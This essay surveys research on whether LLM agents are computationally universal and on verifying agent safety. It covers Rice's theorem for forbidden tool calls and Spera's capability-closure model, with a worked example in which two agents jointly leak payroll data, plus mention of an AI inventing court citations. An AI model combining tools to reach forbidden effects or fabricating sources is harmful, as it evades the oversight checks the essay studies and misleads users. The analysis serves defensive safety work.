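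A Lag system with 2,027 rules simulates the same 15-state machine, and Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly when given one long prompt. A few of the rules add two symbols instead of one. Without those rules the string could never grow, and the system would be only as powerful as a Turing machine whose tape length is limited in proportion to the length of its input.

The simulation is very slow. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated machine one square takes 200 calls to the model if the move is to the left and 980,400 if it is to the right. The proof again requires the model to run without randomness. If random choices caused one error per million calls, the system would have about a 38% chance of completing a single move to the right.

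In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model apply them all. They also got untrained networks, with random internal settings, to apply the same rules. An untrained network can't follow a prompt, so they trained a separate codebook that translates each symbol into an input for the network and translates its outputs back. They concluded that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't give it the ability to compute. An agent can therefore be universal even if its model isn't capable and it plans badly.

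### What the proofs assume

Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network, and many papers claim that transformers are universal. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that most of these proofs use a larger window or more precise arithmetic for longer problems. Such proofs therefore describe a series of different models, whereas a company deploys one model with a fixed window and fixed precision.

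*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs one transformer that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt contains a program for a machine with two tapes, and the transformer writes out the program's steps as it runs. But the number of digits in the transformer's internal calculations has to grow with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time. This growth is slow, but no fixed number of digits is enough for every run. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a fixed number of digits is enough if the context window grows with the memory the task needs.

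With a fixed window and fixed precision, what the system can compute depends on how it handles text that doesn't fit in the window. The first four rows below follow Cui and colleagues' results for simple systems without randomness. The last column assumes that the checker knows the starting text.

| What the system does with text outside the window | What it can compute | Is the plan-checking question decidable? |
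|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a short summary | No more than a machine with fixed memory | Yes |
| Reads from the front and adds one symbol at the end | The same as a Turing machine with tape proportional to its input | Yes, but possibly very slowly |
| The same, but sometimes adds two symbols | Anything computable | No |
| Reads and writes an unlimited memory | Anything computable | No |
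| Calls a tool that runs any program | Anything computable | No |

A system that relies on summaries can't always tell whether two long strings are the same, because a fixed-length summary must lose some details of a long enough string. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex summarise old text, but they can also read and write files, so they belong in a later row. For the last row, Cui and colleagues note that an agent that can run Python programs is universal whatever model it uses, provided those programs have unlimited memory.

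An agent can't simulate every Turing machine if an algorithm can calculate a limit on its memory from the input, because the agent then has finitely many states for each input. The universality theorem in *Neural Paging* (2026) is about agents whose external memory grows with the length of the input, so it fails if an algorithm can calculate such a limit for them.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision isn't universal, even if it can write out its reasoning at any length and reread all of it. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. As the sums get longer, the numbers used to encode token positions eventually repeat, and the weights on individual tokens become so small that they round to zero, so at some length the transformer can no longer produce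 a different answer for each sum. This doesn't contradict the results on Lag systems, because there each call reads only a fixed prompt and two symbols, and only the string outside the window grows.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent becomes universal when it combines fixed-precision transformers with a memory, a loop and a few simple tools for reading and writing. They then used 1,300 arithmetic problems, with up to 30 operations each, to compare single responses from three models with agents that used the same models to work out one operation at a time. On the longest problems, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. With GLM4.5-air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures from badly formatted or unfinished output rose from 11 to 90.

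Once an agent is universal, Rice's theorem applies to it, so no algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether the agent will call a forbidden tool. Real agents, like other real computers, have finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle, though often not in practice.

### Computation and effects

An agent that can compute anything may still be unable to change anything outside its own files. Suppose the office has an agent with four tools. READ and WRITE work on files in one folder, RUN executes programs that can access only that folder, and PAY transfers money from the office's bank account. With READ, WRITE and RUN alone, the agent is universal if its files can grow without limit.

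The administrator removes PAY. None of the remaining tools can change the bank balance, so no sequence of them can either, however long. The same reasoning applies to properties that logic gates preserve when they are combined. The agent can still read an invoice, calculate what the office owes and write "pay this today" in a file, but it cannot make the payment itself.

Suppose the agent originally had a fifth tool, DELETE, which the administrator removed after an accident. Removing it doesn't protect the files, because the agent can still use WRITE to replace a file's contents with empty text, or use RUN to execute a program that deletes the file. To protect the files, the administrator would have to make them read-only for every tool.

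So the administrator has to ask which of the remaining tools can change the bank balance or the files, including through anyone who acts on the agent's output. If a clerk pays every invoice that appears in the agent's folder, WRITE can cause a payment even without PAY. An agent that only produces text can also have effects through its readers, without a tool for carrying them out. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) mentions lawyers who used ChatGPT for a court document and didn't realise that it had invented cases they cited.

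### Safe capabilities that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models how an agent's tools combine. The model has a finite list of capabilities and a finite list of rules, each of which lets an agent with certain capabilities gain certain others. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is that set plus everything the agent can gain from it by applying the rules any number of times. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

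Spera's theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe when combined. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*, *v* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, that *u* and *v* together give *f*. An agent with only *u* or only *v* can't apply the rule, but two agents with one each can reach *f* by working together.

This can't happen if every rule has just one precondition. Any capability the two agents reach together then traces back to a single starting capability, so the agent that had it could have reached the same result alone. Safety checks that only track which single tool leads to which other tool will therefore miss the problem. Spera acknowledges that the effect was already known in logic and that security researchers have studied it for decades as a way for attackers to gain extra privileges. The paper's contribution is applying it to AI agents.

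### Computing a closure

Suppose the office has two agents. The first can read the payroll file and write to "notes". The second can email "notes" to outside addresses. There are three rules:

1. Reading payroll and writing to "notes" together make it possible to put payroll data in "notes".
2. Putting payroll data in "notes" and emailing "notes" together make it possible to leak payroll data, which is forbidden.
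3. Putting payroll data in "notes" and printing "notes" together make it possible to produce a paper copy.

Each agent is safe on its own. The closure of the first agent's capabilities adds only the ability to put payroll data in "notes", and the closure of the second agent's capabilities adds nothing.

To compute the closure for both agents together, Spera's algorithm keeps a count for each rule of how many preconditions are still missing. It takes one available capability at a time and lowers the count of every rule that needs it. When a count reaches 0, the algorithm adds the rule's result to the list of capabilities still to process.

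| Capability processed | Missing for rule 1 | Missing for rule 2 | Missing for rule 3 | New capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Read payroll | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Write to "notes" | 0 | 2 | 2 | Put payroll data in "notes" |
| Email "notes" | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Put payroll data in "notes" | 0 | 0 | 1 | Leak payroll data |
| Leak payroll data | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

Rule 3 never applies, because neither agent can print. The algorithm stops because nothing is left to process. The closure includes the leak, so the two agents are unsafe together.

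The algorithm processes each capability at most once and lowers each rule's count at most once per precondition. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules of up to *k* preconditions, the work is proportional to *n* + *mk*. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with four preconditions each, that is about 21,000 basic steps. The administrator can rerun the algorithm without a tool to see whether removing it would help.

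### Why this is not undecidability

Spera's theorem and Rice's theorem are different claims. In Spera's model, the list of capabilities is finite, rules only add to what an agent has, and no rule requires a capability to be absent, so a fast algorithm can always determine whether a combination is unsafe. Planning with plain facts is in P under the same restrictions.

Undecidability doesn't require two safe components. Suppose a single agent has RUN, unlimited files and a tool for emailing the payroll file. A closure would immediately show that a leak is reachable, but Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm for checking plans can always determine whether a particular program will make the agent send that email.

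The closure can be wrong about a real system if someone leaves out a rule. An administrator who removes COPY from the office server might not think to add a rule that COMPARE and SEND together can leak payroll data one character at a time. The model also doesn't track how many times an agent uses a capability, so it can't represent a limit on total payments.

A *minimal unsafe set* is a set of capabilities that is unsafe but becomes safe if any one of them is removed. Spera mistakenly claims that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would make a fast algorithm unlikely. The closure algorithm can do it quickly by checking the whole set and then checking it again with each capability left out, which takes 21 closures for a set of 20 capabilities. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take exponentially long, because there can be exponentially many.

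The difference between the two theorems also affects proposals to limit the length of an agent's plans. Osogami argues that single actions are harmless because developers can exclude the harmful ones, and that short combinations add little risk. Osogami adds that nobody can be certain about sequences of thousands or millions of actions. Regulators would therefore limit how many steps an agent may take autonomously. In the simplest version, they would allow sequences of *T* steps once they knew that all shorter ones had very low risk.

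In Spera's model, a limited test of this kind can determine whether an agent can reach a forbidden capability. No plan needs to apply a rule more than once, so with 5,000 rules, an agent that can reach a forbidden capability can do so within 5,000 steps. On a universal system, no algorithm can calculate such a limit for every case, and safe results at shorter lengths don't guarantee that the next step is safe. For example, a plan can count down from a large number before it performs the forbidden action. Short plans aren't necessarily safe either, since the original payroll leak takes two steps.

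### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 *trajectories* (records of how an agent or a planned task uses a series of tools) from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. At least one step depended on several capabilities together in 42.6% of all the trajectories, 47.4% of those from ToolBench and 36.5% of those from TaskBench.

These figures show that joint dependencies are common, so a model in which each step depends on only one earlier step would misrepresent many tasks. They don't show how often combinations cause harm, and Spera states that they don't show that any safety incident occurred. Most joint dependencies are ordinary. In Spera's example of booking a trip, an agent needs a customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price. To measure harm, Spera would have had to specify forbidden outcomes and count how often sets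 of tools that were safe separately reached them when combined.

In another test, with realistic tool delays, a simple workflow planner started a step before all its requirements were ready in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. A planner based on Spera's model never did this, because it is designed to wait. Starting too early can make a task fail, but it isn't the same as reaching a forbidden capability.

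The 42.6% figure also depends on how Spera identified the dependencies. TaskBench came with dependency labels, but for ToolBench a program inferred them. Two people checked a sample of 50 ToolBench trajectories and agreed well, though the program could still have counted too many or too few dependencies. The paper describes tests on two more collections with independent labels, but lists their results as pending.

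Spera has a commercial interest in the method. The paper lists an affiliation with the company Minerva CQ and a provisional patent on the method. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), applies the same closure to customer-service AI and claims that one computation can both certify safety and find opportunities for revenue. This doesn't affect the theorem's proof, which readers can check in a few lines, but it is a reason to wait for independent results on the data.

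### Systems built from proven parts

Spera concludes that a system whose designers check its components separately "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety". Melo and colleagues' proposal to build safe AI systems from proven parts is compatible with this conclusion, because it requires every permitted way of combining parts to preserve the desired property. Spera assumes only that each component is safe alone, and pooling the components' capabilities doesn't preserve that safety.

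The office can get a guarantee by proving something stronger about each agent. Suppose every agent must preserve the condition that payroll data exists only in the payroll folder. The agent that can copy payroll data into "notes" fails this test, and the administrator can reject it without knowing that an email agent exists. An agent that reads payroll data but can write only to the payroll folder passes. So does an agent that can only email "notes", since it never moves data out of the payroll folder. Any number of agents that pass can work together for any length of time without leaking payroll data. However, the administrator will reject the copying agent even in an office where nobody can send "notes" anywhere.

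*Assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method from software verification, can avoid some of these rejections. Each component comes with a guarantee and a list of what it assumes about the others. The email agent might guarantee never to send payroll data, assuming that nobody puts any in "notes". Before combining the two agents, the administrator checks this assumption and finds that the first agent can violate it. According to Spera, this method checks a fixed combination against a property chosen in advance, while the closure covers everything a growing set of capabilities could reach. Both methods would catch the payroll leak if someone had written down that "notes" can carry payroll data.
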